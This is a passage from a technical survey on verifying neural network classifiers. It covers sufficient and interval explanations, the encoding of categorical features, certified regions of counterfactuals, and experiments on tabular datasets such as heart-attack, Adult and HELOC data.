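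The usual algorithm starts with every feature fixed. It frees one feature at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the label can now change. If the label can change, the algorithm fixes that feature again before moving on to the next. In an example by Bassan and colleagues, a network with three inputs gives the point (0, 1, 1) a score of 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. If the first feature varies between 0 and 1 while the others stay fixed, the scores range from 15 to 22 and from 46 to 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the second and third features are a sufficient explanation. Gopinath and colleagues had used a similar procedure in 2019. For one recorded encounter, it showed that the speeds of both aircraft were irrelevant to the advice "clear of conflict" when the intruder's distance, bearing and heading were fixed.

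Such an explanation is a box in which each fixed feature has zero width, so it has no volume unless every feature is free. Letting the fixed features vary too, as far as the verifier allows, widens the box and gives what Labbaf and colleagues call an interval explanation.

The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. Suppose the adversarial point is (1, 1) in the two-input network, and free features can vary over the whole allowed box. If the algorithm tries x1 first, the verifier accepts freeing it, because every point with x2 = 1 is adversarial, including (0, 1), where the labels tie. Freeing x2 as well would include the original input, so x2 stays fixed. Its interval can't be widened either, since (0, 0.9) is safe. The certified region is therefore the top edge of the box, which has zero area.

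If x2 comes first, the verifier accepts again, because every point with x1 = 1 is adversarial. This time x1 stays fixed, but its interval can then grow to 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, and the region reaches the maximum area of 3. The explanation is minimal in both cases. Interpolation considers all the features at once, so its result doesn't depend on their order, but it does depend on the proof.

### Many queries, larger networks

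The greedy algorithm needs at least one verifier call per feature, so an image with 784 pixels needs at least 784. Interpolation needs only one call to a solver. Two recent methods reduce the work for feature-fixing explanations.

Bassan and colleagues first run the algorithm on a smaller network, made by merging units that behave alike. The smaller network returns a range for each score that always contains the original network's score. An explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original, though it may fix more features than necessary. The method then enlarges the network in steps and tries to free more features at each one.

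*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) introduces the other method, FaVeX. It tests features in batches and frees the whole batch if the proof succeeds. Otherwise it uses binary search within the batch or goes through the features one at a time. It also reuses the case splits from earlier proofs.

FaVeX accounts for verifier timeouts. In an example with nine features from a breast-cancer dataset, each feature can change by up to 0.6. The verifier proves that the first five can vary together without changing the label, finds that the label can change when the sixth also varies, and times out on the seventh. The standard algorithm fixes the seventh feature, frees the eighth, and fixes the ninth after another timeout. The explanation therefore consists of features 6, 7 and 9, although only the sixth is known to matter.

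FaVeX marks the seventh feature as unknown and lets it vary in all later tests. The verifier then finds label changes for both the eighth and ninth features. The result separates the features that can change the label (6, 8 and 9) from the one that remains undecided (7). This explanation is more informative than the standard one, but it gives a smaller inner approximation here because it frees five features instead of six.

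With these improvements, De Palma and colleagues obtained explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. The method only needs yes-or-no answers, so it can use the fastest specialised verifiers. Interpolation needs a solver that also records its proof, and the solver used for Space Explanations has no special techniques for neural networks. Labbaf and colleagues found that its running time stayed fairly steady with larger images but rose steeply with more layers.

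Feature-fixing explanations are also easier to read. "The label stays the same as long as these three features do" is a complete statement that anyone can check against a record. The weak interpolant x1 + x2 < 1 allows more inputs than any box inside it, but a reader must know x2 to tell how far x1 can rise.

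## Categorical and numerical features in one region

The methods so far treat every point in the box of allowed inputs as a possible input. This is nearly true for images, because a pixel can take 256 closely spaced values. In tabular data, however, many points in the box are not possible inputs. A loan applicant's record may contain an income, a number of children, a level of education and a marital status. The number of children must be a whole number, and education and marital status must each come from a fixed set of categories. A certified region is useful only for the valid records in it, meaning the inputs that could describe a real case.

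### Writing records as constraints

Numerical features need little change. Networks usually receive them in scaled form, for example as income minus its average, divided by its standard deviation. Scaling is linear, so a certified box of scaled inputs converts directly into a box in dollars and years. For an integer feature, only the whole numbers in the interval count, so a range of 2.3 to 5.8 children means 3, 4 or 5 children.

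Categories have no natural order, so most networks receive them in one-hot encoding, which represents a categorical feature with k values as k inputs, where one is 1 and the rest are 0. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) write this as k binary variables that add up to 1. For an ordered feature with k levels, such as education, they use k binary variables with f1 ≥ f2 ≥ … ≥ fk, so the third of five levels is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Some attributes are fixed, and others can change in only one direction. For example, a person seeking a better decision later will be older by then, so age gets a lower limit at its current value.

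The table shows these constraints in a linear relaxation, a mixed-integer program and a formula for an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. An SMT solver takes logical formulas that contain arithmetic, so it can handle "or" directly.

| Feature or rule | Linear relaxation | Mixed-integer program | SMT formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | l ≤ x ≤ u | the same | the same |
| Integer | l ≤ x ≤ u | also x whole | also x whole |
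| Ordered, k levels | 1 ≥ f1 ≥ … ≥ fk ≥ 0 | also each f is 0 or 1 | also each f is 0 or 1 |
| Category, k values | every f ≥ 0, sum 1 | also each f is 0 or 1 | exactly one f is true |
| Fixed attribute | x = x0 | the same | the same |
| Age | x ≥ current age | the same | the same |
| No mortgage under 18 | age ≥ 18m, 0 ≤ m ≤ 1 | also m is 0 or 1 | m = 0 or age ≥ 18 |

In the mortgage rule, m is 1 for records with a mortgage. The linear relaxation also lets through a nine-year-old with half a mortgage.

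Some columns mix numbers with codes. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, gives an example from credit data, a column for the months since someone's last missed payment. It contains either a number of months or one of the codes −7, −8 and −9, which stand for different reasons why there is no number. Going from −7 to −8 has nothing in common with going from 7 months to 8. Russell replaces the column with one indicator for each code, an indicator d for "has a number", and a numerical variable c. The indicators add up to 1, and

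F − (F − L)·d ≤ c ≤ F + (U − F)·d,

where L and U are the limits on the number and F is a fixed filler value. If d = 1, c can be any allowed number, and if d = 0, it must equal F. As *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) points out, this also suits missing values when the reason is known.

These constraints define a polytope whose corners are all valid, so minimising a linear function over it gives a valid record. Russell warns that this fails once the classifier's condition is added, because the condition cuts through the polytope and creates corners with fractional indicators. The indicators then have to be binary variables.

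### Rules that link columns

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses realistic records to attack classifiers of tabular data. One of its examples of an impossible record is a web page on which 100 per cent of the links are empty and 20 per cent lead to other sites. If an empty link can't lead to another site, the inequality empty + external ≤ 100 excludes this page.

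CaFA also learns rules from the data, in the form of denial constraints. A denial constraint lists comparisons between two records that cannot all hold together, such as "same degree" and "different years of schooling". CaFA tests a new record by comparing it with records from the training data. Suppose one of these has a bachelor's degree and 16 years of schooling. The new record must then either have a different degree or have 16 years of schooling too. An SMT solver accepts this as it stands. A mixed-integer program needs an indicator d for the degree and a large constant M:

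16 − M(1 − d) ≤ years ≤ 16 + M(1 − d).

Each rule produces one such condition for every training record, so CaFA keeps only the highest-ranked rules and the most useful records to compare with. It also accepts a rule if up to 1 per cent of the data violate it, because otherwise a single malformed record could disqualify a good rule.

A missing rule does less harm to certification than a false one. If a rule is missing, the verifier has to prove more than necessary, which may shrink the region but leaves it sound. A false rule excludes real people from the proof, so the certificate doesn't apply to them. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore check that their record satisfies the rules used in the proof.

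### Fractional categories

Suppose x2 in the two-input network is a category with two values, coded −1 and +1. The valid records now lie on two line segments, x2 = −1 and x2 = +1, with x1 between 0 and 2 on each. With more categorical features, the input space has one such slice for every combination of categories. The points (0, 0) and (1, 0), used so far as the original input and the adversarial example, are no longer valid records.

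On both slices, g = x1 + max(0, x1 − 1), which is nonnegative exactly when x1 ≥ 0. The adversarial set is therefore x1 ≥ 0 on each slice, with a total length of 4 across the two slices and ties at x1 = 0.

A verifier that uses the relaxed encoding lets x2 take any value from −1 to 1. In one-hot terms, x2 is the indicator for +1 minus the indicator for −1, so x2 = 0 means half of each category. A convex set with records from both slices also contains the points between those records, and the verifier has to prove that these points are adversarial. Many of them are not, because the safe trapezoid lies between the slices. The best convex set is still x1 ≥ 1/2, which covers 1.5 of the 2 units of length in each slice, so it misses a quarter of the true set. Tilting the edge doesn't help, because the set loses more in one slice than it gains in the other.

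The certificate for x1 ≥ 1/2 is sound, but it gives up real records to avoid errors at points that no record can occupy. The effect on other regions from earlier sections is worse:

| Region | Area with x2 continuous | Length at x2 = −1 | Length at x2 = +1 | Share of adversarial records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest square (LEVIS-α) | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Linear polytope at (1, 0) | 2.75 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
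| x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| x1 ≥ 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Each slice separately | – | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The square lies entirely between the slices. The linear polytope excludes half the records because they lie along the edges of the two corners it leaves out.

Searches for single points have the same problem. The nearest point on the class boundary to the record (1, 1) is (1/2, 1/2), which nobody could act on as advice because it is three-quarters of one category and a quarter of the other.

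### One region per slice

The simplest remedy is to fix the categories and certify each slice separately. At x2 = +1, h1 is always on, and the pre-activation of h2 is x1 − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1. If the lower line for h2 has slope a, the linear lower bound is

L(x1) = (1 + a)x1 − a.

A slope of 0 gives L = x1 and certifies the whole slice. A slope of 1, which was best for the full box, gives L = 2x1 − 1 and fails to certify the same quarter as before, so the slopes must be chosen again for each slice. The slice at x2 = −1 gives the same result with the two units swapped.

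*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies that a decision does not depend on sensitive features such as race. It fixes these features at one combination of values, which slices every activation polytope with hyperplanes of the form xi = si, and runs GeoCert on the remaining features. It repeats this for every combination and keeps the smallest radius. If the person at the centre gets the same label in every slice, everyone whose other features lie within that radius also gets that label, whatever their sensitive features. *FairProof* measures the distance to each facet's hyperplane rather than to the facet itself. This can make the radius smaller, but it simplifies the cryptographic proof that lets a company show it computed the certificate correctly without revealing its weights.

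Certificates like this suggest that a mixed region can be described readably by a convex set for the numerical features and a list of allowed values for each categorical feature. In the two-input network, the region is "x1 from 0 to 2, x2 either value". The description stays short however many slices it covers, but the work of proving it grows with the number of slices. That number is the product of the category counts, so eight features with five categories each give 390,625 slices. A DNA sequence of 20 bases, with four possibilities for each, gives about a trillion.

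Maragno and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing categorical features at the person's own values and building their regions from numerical features alone. From such a region, an applicant can learn that any salary between $50,000 and $54,200 would lead to approval, but not whether a different type of job would. *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) divides the input domain into larger parts and prunes the network separately for each part, which makes each proof easier.

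The structure of some models keeps the enumeration small. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) covers neural additive models, whose score is a sum of separate functions that each use only a few features. For each function, its algorithm tries every combination of values if there are few enough, and otherwise uses bounds. The number of combinations to try is therefore a sum over the functions rather than a product over all the features. An ordinary ReLU network mixes all its features in the first layer, so its enumeration can't be split up this way.

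### The convex hull of allowed changes

A certificate may need to cover only records that differ from the original in a few columns. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, study the corresponding problem for images, in which an attacker can change at most t pixels by any amount. The set of images the attacker can produce (an ℓ0 ball) is not convex. They work out its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Let δi be the change in feature i as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. The hull then consists of all the points in the box of allowed inputs with

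δ1 + δ2 + … + δk ≤ t.

The minimum of a linear function over a convex hull is the same as its minimum over the original set. The verifier computes how much each feature alone could lower the function, then subtracts the t largest reductions from the function's value at the original input. In one example, two of three features can change and the function is 2y1 − 3y2 + 7y3. Its value at the original input is 3.95, and the three features can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. The minimum is therefore 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. Using the whole box would give −12. Using only the inequality for the sum of the δi, without the box, would give 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15.

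With many features, the set defined by that inequality alone has almost the same volume as the hull but gives much looser bounds. With more than four changed pixels, even the box did better in their tests. Volume is therefore a poor guide to how well a verifier can handle a set.

One-hot groups differ from pixels because changing a category moves two inputs at once, one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Counting inputs separately would count the change twice and would also allow records with two categories or none. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen have a version for colour images that counts a pixel's three colour values as one change. This solves the counting problem, but the three values can still move independently, whereas the inputs of a one-hot group must add up to 1. The hull for at most t category changes keeps that condition for every group and adds

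Σ (1 − indicator of the original category) ≤ t,

where the sum runs over the groups. The minimum of a linear function follows the same rule as before: find the best replacement in each group, then add up the t largest reductions.

The hull helps only when t is smaller than the number of categorical features. The two-input network has one categorical feature, so the hull for one change is the whole interval from −1 to 1, and the certified share stays at 75 per cent. Even an exact hull may not give a proof, because the verifier still has to relax the ReLUs over it. For a classifier of small colour photographs, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bounds could not verify any of the 61 images known to be robust to a one-pixel change. The bounds were more useful inside a complete verifier that splits the problem into smaller sets of pixels, where they made the hardest tasks 1.24 to 7.07 times faster.

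### Bounds that hold only at valid records

A linear bound does not have to be correct at fractional categories if its only purpose is to certify records. In the two-input network, write p for the indicator of x2 = +1 and q for the indicator of x2 = −1. At every valid record,

h1 ≥ p and h2 ≥ q.

For example, the first inequality reduces to x1 + 1 ≥ 1 at x2 = +1 and to h1 ≥ 0 at x2 = −1. Adding the two inequalities gives g ≥ p + q − 1 = 0, which certifies every record in both slices. The bound on h1 is false at (0, 0), where h1 = 0 and p = 1/2, but the certificate still holds because (0, 0) is not a record.

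Such bounds are easy to find for a first-layer unit that depends on a single categorical feature. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) notes that one can compute the unit's output for each category in advance, which makes the ReLU an exactly linear function of the indicators. With several categorical features, this no longer works because the weights add up inside the ReLU. For this case the paper derives the tightest linear description of one ReLU over the relaxed one-hot groups. The description has one upper bound for every way of picking one value from each group, and none is redundant, so the number of bounds is again the product of the category counts. However, a solver can find the most violated bound in time proportional to the number of one-hot inputs, so it can add bounds only as needed.

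Fractional categories also satisfy these inequalities, so the inequalities alone do not recover the missing quarter. They make a mixed-integer program easier to solve, and the program's binary variables exclude the fractional points. The paper's experiments used images, whose inputs form a box, so they do not show how much the one-hot version helps.

### Mixed-integer search

A mixed-integer program can keep the indicators binary and search a proposed region for a record with a different label. If the solver proves that there is none, the region is certified. For the two-input network, one query covers the whole domain. The solver splits on x2, finds no safe record in either slice, and certifies the domain. In the worst case the solver must check every combination of categories, but it can often rule out many at once.

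Mohammadi and colleagues use this kind of search to find the nearest record with a different decision. They begin with a small distance and double it until the search finds such a record. Small distances leave the states of many hidden units fixed, so the early searches are easier. Each failed search also certifies a ball of records, since it proves that every valid record up to that distance has the same label. They also tried an SMT solver, which became impractical much sooner as the networks grew.

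Evolutionary search is the most popular way to find counterfactuals with categorical features, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026). It can find a record with a different label but can't prove there is no closer one. A mixed-integer solver proves its bounds. In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022), it produced useful bounds in three minutes on networks with two layers of up to 2,048 units each.

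### Measuring the size of a mixed region

Ordinary volume does not work for mixed regions, because every slice has zero volume. With one-hot encoding, even the set of all valid records has zero volume, because the indicators in each group add up to 1.

The simplest replacement is to add up the volume of the numerical part in each slice, as the table for the two-input network did with lengths. This gives every combination of categories the same weight, however rare it is. If every feature is discrete, one can count valid records instead. For example, Ben-Tov and colleagues use a version of the Adult income dataset with seven categorical features, six ordinal features and no continuous ones. Like the image counts reported for PARADE, the number of records grows exponentially with the number of features, and it includes implausible combinations unless the rules exclude them.

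The share of dataset records inside the region accounts for how common each combination is, and it can reverse a ranking based on total length. Suppose 90 per cent of people have x2 = +1, and x1 is evenly spread in both slices. The region x1 + x2 ≥ 1 covers all of the common slice and almost none of the rare one, so it contains 90 per cent of people. The region x1 ≥ 1/2 has a greater total length but contains only 75 per cent. The weakness of this measure is that a region around an unusual applicant may contain nobody else in the dataset, even if its feature ranges are wide.

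Some certificates cover no valid inputs. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) looks for the lowest confidence above which a prediction is robust to small changes in the numerical features. For the largest changes tested on the Adult dataset, the verifier returned a confidence that no valid input could reach.

### Distance, units and cost

A radius requires a distance that combines both kinds of features. The usual choices are variants of Gower's distance, according to *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022). Mohammadi and colleagues divide each numerical change by the feature's range, count a change of category as 1, and average over all the features. With 13 features, one change of category adds 1/13, or about 0.077, to the distance. A certified radius of 0.05 therefore allows no change of category, although a single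 numerical feature could move by up to 65 per cent of its range.

Without such scaling, the choice of units can decide which of two records looks more robust. Suppose the nearest change that would reverse the decision for Ann is $6,000 more income, and for Ben it is 4 more years in a job. With income in thousands of dollars, Ann's radius is 6 and Ben's is 4. With income in tens of thousands, Ann's radius falls to 0.6 while Ben's stays at 4, so the ranking reverses. Rescaling a feature doesn't affect coverage, because it multiplies the volumes of the certified region and the true region by the same factor.

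Dividing by the range removes the units but makes the result depend on extreme values. Adding one billionaire to the dataset makes all other differences in income negligible. Russell instead divides by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, which outliers hardly affect. This deviation is always zero for a binary indicator, so Russell uses the standard deviation multiplied by a constant. The paper gives the constant as 1.48, but its formula yields the reciprocal, 0.67. With the printed value, changes of category count less than half as much as they would with 0.67.

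CaFA measures the effort of an attack by the largest change in any ordered feature, as a share of its range, and by the number of features changed, counting a whole one-hot group as one. It limits the largest change, to 1/30 of the range in the main experiments, and then reduces the number of changed features by freezing the least important feature after each successful attack. During the attack, it rounds integer features and switches each category as a whole, so the encoding stays valid. An SMT solver then adjusts some features to satisfy the mined rules.

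The same two limits could define a region to certify, such as all valid records that differ in at most two columns, with every numerical change at most 1/30 of the range. Its convex hull follows from the two formulas above, with the δi of the ordered features and the terms for the one-hot groups together adding up to at most 2. This total is only a rough measure of effort, because every change of category counts the same, whether it is moving to another city or correcting a misspelled job title. Ben-Tov and colleagues note that other researchers assign a monetary cost to each feature, but someone has to set those costs by hand for every dataset.

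## What experiments on tabular datasets show

Most tests of certified regions on tabular data come from research on explaining neural networks' decisions. They use public medical, credit and census datasets, and networks small enough for exact solvers to handle.

### Interpolation compared with intervals

Labbaf and colleagues tested their space explanations, the regions that Craig interpolation extracts from a proof, on two tabular datasets and on MNIST.

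| Dataset | Features | Labels | Hidden units | Records explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 13 | 2 | 50 | 303 |
| Obesity | 15 | 7 | 10, 20 and 10 | 50 |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 200 | 50 |

The main baseline was the interval explanation, which fixes as few features as possible and then widens the fixed ones into intervals. The published algorithm works on decision trees, so Labbaf and colleagues wrote a version for networks. It calls a verifier repeatedly and limits the number of attempts to widen each feature. The table gives averages per record for the heart-attack network with the weak variant of interpolation.

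| Method | Features relaxed | Inequalities | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features either fixed or free | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolation from the record | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |
| Interpolation from the fixed-or-free region | 100% | 45.3 | 1 | 0.39 s |
| Interpolation from the interval region | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 s |

The call counts in the last two rows cover only the interpolation step. A feature counts as relaxed if the region lets it differ at all from the record's value. Interval explanations relax 79 per cent of the 13 features on average and leave between two and three fixed, so many of the boxes have no volume. A higher limit on attempts might have relaxed more features.

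When Labbaf and colleagues compared the two kinds of region for the same record, each consistently included points that the other left out, even when one relaxed more features. Starting the interpolation from the interval region avoids the choice between them, and checks confirmed that the resulting region was strictly larger.

### Long formulas and time-outs

The weak interpolants have 51 inequalities for the heart-attack network, about 46 for obesity and 209 for MNIST. These counts match the number of hidden units plus the number of rival labels (50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9), which is also the number of inequalities in the polytope on which a network is linear and keeps its label. This suggests that the proofs fixed nearly every unit in the state it has at the starting record. If so, the region is probably close to that polytope until the unnecessary inequalities are removed.

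Removing unnecessary inequalities was practical on the heart-attack data. Using one unsatisfiable core reduced the average number from 51 to 38.8 in 0.56 seconds, and the thorough version of Reduce lowered it to 6.4 in 7.95 seconds, so about six linear conditions are enough, on average, to guarantee a prediction. For the strong variant, the thorough version took 16.77 seconds per record, or 85 minutes for all 303 records, which was within the two-hour limit for each dataset.

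On the obesity data, using an unsatisfiable core removed only about four of the 46 inequalities and raised the time from 0.30 to 35.37 seconds. The thorough version ran out of time, so it needed more than 144 seconds per record on average. The strong variant also did worse than on the heart-attack data, relaxing 72 per cent of the features rather than 97 per cent.

On MNIST, interpolation alone took about 10 seconds per image. Except for "stronger", which fixes all the pixels, the variants relaxed every pixel, but even the simpler reduction timed out for them. The "weaker" variant's formulas averaged 67,331 inequalities, too many for a person to read.

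### Why projections exaggerate

Labbaf and colleagues illustrate their regions by projecting them onto two features. A pair of values appears in the projection if some values of the other 11 features put the point inside the region. Those other values can differ from pair to pair and need not resemble the patient's own.

In the two-input network, the safe trapezoid fills 19 per cent of the box, but its projection onto x2 covers the interval from −1 to 1 because the trapezoid reaches both ends at x1 = 0. The gap between a region's share of the projection and its share of the volume grows with the number of features. A box that covers 80 per cent of the range of each of 13 features covers 64 per cent of the area in a projection onto any two features but only 5.5 per cent of the volume. In the experiments, the "weaker" regions filled the entire projection, although none of them filled the input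 space.

The Capture strategy produces slices, which show what the patient could change while everything else stays the same. After thorough reduction, Capture's region for age and cholesterol was larger than the matching slice of an ordinary interpolant in 65 per cent of cases. In the other 35 per cent, neither contained the other.

The published tables compare relaxed features, formula lengths, running times and which region contains which. They don't give volumes or coverage, so the experiments can't show how much of the true region an explanation captures.

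### Categories as real numbers

The solver works in linear real arithmetic, in which every input can take any real value in its range. Several of the heart-attack features are categorical, including sex and the type of chest pain. The fixed-or-free method made 13 solver calls, which suggests that each column entered the network as a single number rather than as a one-hot group.

Labbaf and colleagues analysed several pairs of features, including the third and twelfth. In the dataset's usual column order, these are the type of chest pain, which has four whole-number codes, and the number of major blood vessels visible on a scan. A region that allows pain types from 1.4 to 2.6 therefore contains only one actual type.

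As with fractional categories, the certificate remains sound but the region may be smaller than necessary. A convex region that includes codes 0 and 2 must also include code 1, even if the network's output for that type of pain is quite different. One-hot encoding would let a region include the first and third types without the second, provided the region's categories are given as a list.

### Regions of counterfactual explanations

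A counterfactual explanation gives someone a changed version of their record that would have received a different decision. Mathematically, this is an adversarial example used for a helpful purpose. A region of counterfactuals is a convex inner approximation of the adversarial region.

Maragno and colleagues fix the size of the region in advance and look for the nearest place where it fits. For a record x̂ and a radius ρ, they solve

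minimise the distance from x to x̂, subject to h(x + s) ≥ τ for every s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ,

where h is the network's score and τ is the threshold for the better decision. LEVIS does the opposite for a fixed centre, finding the largest radius that fits there.

The condition covers infinitely many changes s, so a solver can't list them all. The algorithm, which comes from robust optimisation, alternates between two mixed-integer programs:

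1. Propose the nearest point x that gets the better decision, both as it stands and after each change on a list. The list starts with no change at all.
2. Attack the proposal by finding the change s within the radius that gives the lowest score.
3. If that score is still high enough, stop. Otherwise add s to the list and go back to step 1.

Take the original input (0, 0) of the two-input network and suppose that the "wrong" label is the decision the person wants. Let the region be a square with ρ = 0.25, and measure distance as the sum of the changes in the two features. The first proposal is (0.5, 0), which lies on the class boundary. The attack moves it 0.25 to the left, where g = −0.5. The second proposal must withstand that change, so it moves to (0.75, 0). No point in the square around it has a negative g, and the algorithm returns

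0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −0.25 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.25.

This square covers only 8 per cent of the adversarial region. A larger one would fit further to the right, but the person would have to change more to reach its centre.

For a ReLU network, the algorithm always finishes in finitely many rounds with a small tolerance. The score can then fall below the threshold by up to that tolerance, which Maragno and colleagues set to 0.0000001. Raising the threshold by the same amount restores a strict guarantee, apart from the solver's rounding errors.

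### Results and time limits

The tests used three datasets from a public repository: Banknote Authentication with 4 features, Diabetes with 8, and Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, with 34. None has categorical features. Maragno and colleagues scaled every feature from 0 to 1 and gave the algorithm 1,000 seconds for each of 20 records. The table shows the mean times for boxes with ρ = 0.05, in which each feature can vary over a tenth of its range.

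| Hidden units | Banknote | Diabetes | Ionosphere | Ionosphere records unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 s | 1.0 s | 3.0 s | 0 of 20 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 229.7 s | 10 of 20 |
| 50 | 1.4 s | 1.8 s | 19.1 s | 1 of 20 |
| 100 | 1.8 s | 5.9 s | 289.6 s | 10 of 20 |

The averages must exclude the unfinished records, because ten runs of 1,000 seconds alone would raise the mean to at least 500 seconds. An unfinished run still has a proposal, and the solver can measure the radius of the largest box around it that is free of violations. That radius averaged 0.039 for the network with three hidden layers, not far below the target. It averaged 0.000 for the network with 100 units, so those people would have received a point with no usable room around it.

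Ball-shaped regions took longer overall. On Ionosphere, 51 of 80 runs across the four networks did not finish at a radius of 0.01, compared with 18 of 80 at 0.05. Maragno and colleagues describe the smaller radius as faster, which is inconsistent with the results for these networks.

Each violation the attack finds adds another copy of the network to the proposing program, while the attacking program stays the same size. In a test on an ensemble of 100 decision trees, proposal time grew exponentially with the number of rounds, but the attacks stayed fast. For single trees, a faster version keeps the whole box inside one leaf, the tree's counterpart of an activation region. The resulting box is valid but lies further from the person's record, especially when ρ is large.

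Maragno and colleagues also compared their algorithm with an earlier gradient-based method by Dominguez-Olmedo and others, using ten records for each network and larger radii. At ρ = 0.2, between 0 and 40 per cent of the earlier method's answers kept the decision changed at every point within that radius. The new algorithm achieved 100 per cent, except on Diabetes, where two of the ten runs ran out of time. Almost all the earlier method's answers changed the decision at the suggested point itself, so checking only those points would have hidden the difference.

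A user can choose ρ based on how accurately people carry out a recommendation. If the errors in the features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a box contains all of a person's errors with 90 per cent probability when ρ is 2.5σ for 8 features and 3.0σ for 34. For the same probability, a ball needs a radius of 3.7σ for 8 features and 6.7σ for 34. These values are cautious because a person who lands outside the region may still get the better decision.

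### Guarding against a changed model

An inner approximation is a set of counterfactuals guaranteed to be valid for one trained network. If a bank retrains its network while an applicant is raising their income, the new network may still refuse the application. Some recent work therefore certifies a single counterfactual against changes to the model rather than to the input, so that the guarantee covers many networks.

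Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, replace each weight and bias with an interval extending δ on either side of its value. They then use a mixed-integer program to find the lowest score the counterfactual can receive. If that score still gives the better decision, the counterfactual is valid for every network whose parameters lie within these intervals.

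In the two-input network, the lowest possible score at (1, 0) is

2(1 − δ)(1 − 2δ) − 1 − δ,

which stays positive for δ up to 0.157. The centre of the square found above, (0.75, 0), tolerates changes up to 0.088. The nearest counterfactual, (0.5, 0), tolerates none.

The two guarantees often improve together, as they do here, but neither replaces the other. Maragno and colleagues show this with a linear classifier. Suppose it approves everyone with x2 ≥ 1, and a recommended record has x1 = 20 and x2 = 1.1. The applicant can miss either value by 0.1 and still be approved. But if retraining changes the weight of x1 from 0 to −0.01, the rule becomes x2 ≥ 1 + 0.01·x1. The applicant then needs an x2 of at least 1.2, so the recommendation fails.

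Jiang and colleagues used four standard datasets. The task in Adult is to predict from census records whether someone has a high income, and in COMPAS it is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Give Me Some Credit and HELOC (home equity line of credit) both concern loan repayment. The networks had two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units each. The table shows how often the nearest counterfactual, found with a mixed-integer program, was still valid on retrained networks, with and without requiring it to be robust to small changes in the model.

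| Dataset | Records | Attributes | Valid after retraining, nearest | Valid after retraining, robust | Increase in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,832 | 13 | 48.5% | 100% | 2.3 times |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 7 | 25.6% | 99.8% | 1.8 times |
| Give Me Some Credit | 115,527 | 10 | 63.3% | 100% | 1.4 times |
| HELOC | 9,871 | 21 | 22% | 100% | 2.2 times |

The proof covers only parameter changes up to δ, but training from scratch can change the parameters by any amount, so the proof does not guarantee the high figures after retraining. Those figures are measurements from 20 records per dataset, with five repetitions, and 15 retrained networks.

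These robust counterfactuals were often unlike any real record. In *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023) address this by restricting the search to the convex hull of the person's own record and several nearby training records that already pass the robustness test. Their method, PROPLACE, alternates between proposing a record and finding the changed network that gives it the lowest score, much as Maragno and colleagues alternate between records and changes to them. The hull is only a search space, and most of it may have the unwanted label, because one of its corners is the person's own record, which has that label.

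On 50 records from each of the same four datasets, every PROPLACE counterfactual was valid on all 20 retrained networks. On a standard outlier score, where 1 is typical and values above 1.5 indicate an outlier, PROPLACE's counterfactuals scored between 1.04 and 1.24, compared with 1.69 to 2.48 for the nearest robust counterfactuals. PROPLACE's more realistic counterfactuals were almost twice as far from the original records as the nearest robust ones on Adult, about 30 per cent farther on HELOC and about equally far on the other two datasets.

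In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) studied 182 test cases from German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. For 38 of them, flipping the label of a single training record and retraining the network changed the prediction. Their search favours training records whose activation patterns resemble the test case's, but it does not certify any region.

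### Linear regions in tables of records

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, explain predictions on tabular data using the network's exact linear function at each record. Their method, Re3, identifies which units are on and multiplies out the remaining weights, as in the derivation of the activation polytope. The coefficients show exactly how much each feature contributes to the score. The same function also gives the score for a "what if" change to the record, as long as the changed record stays in the same region.

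The trained networks had 8 hidden units in one layer, 12 in two layers, or 28 in three layers (16, 8 and 4). For the smallest and largest networks, the table gives the number of regions that contain at least one training record and the share of test records in the most common region.

| Dataset | Features | Records | Regions, 8 units | Regions, 28 units | Largest share, 8 units | Largest share, 28 units |
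|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 4 | 150 | 12 | 35 | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Seeds (wheat kernels) | 7 | 210 | 26 | 52 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 31,991 | 66 | 1,226 | 12.6% | 3.8% |
| Diabetes health survey | 16 | 253,680 | 14 | 1,456 | 66.6% | 5.4% |
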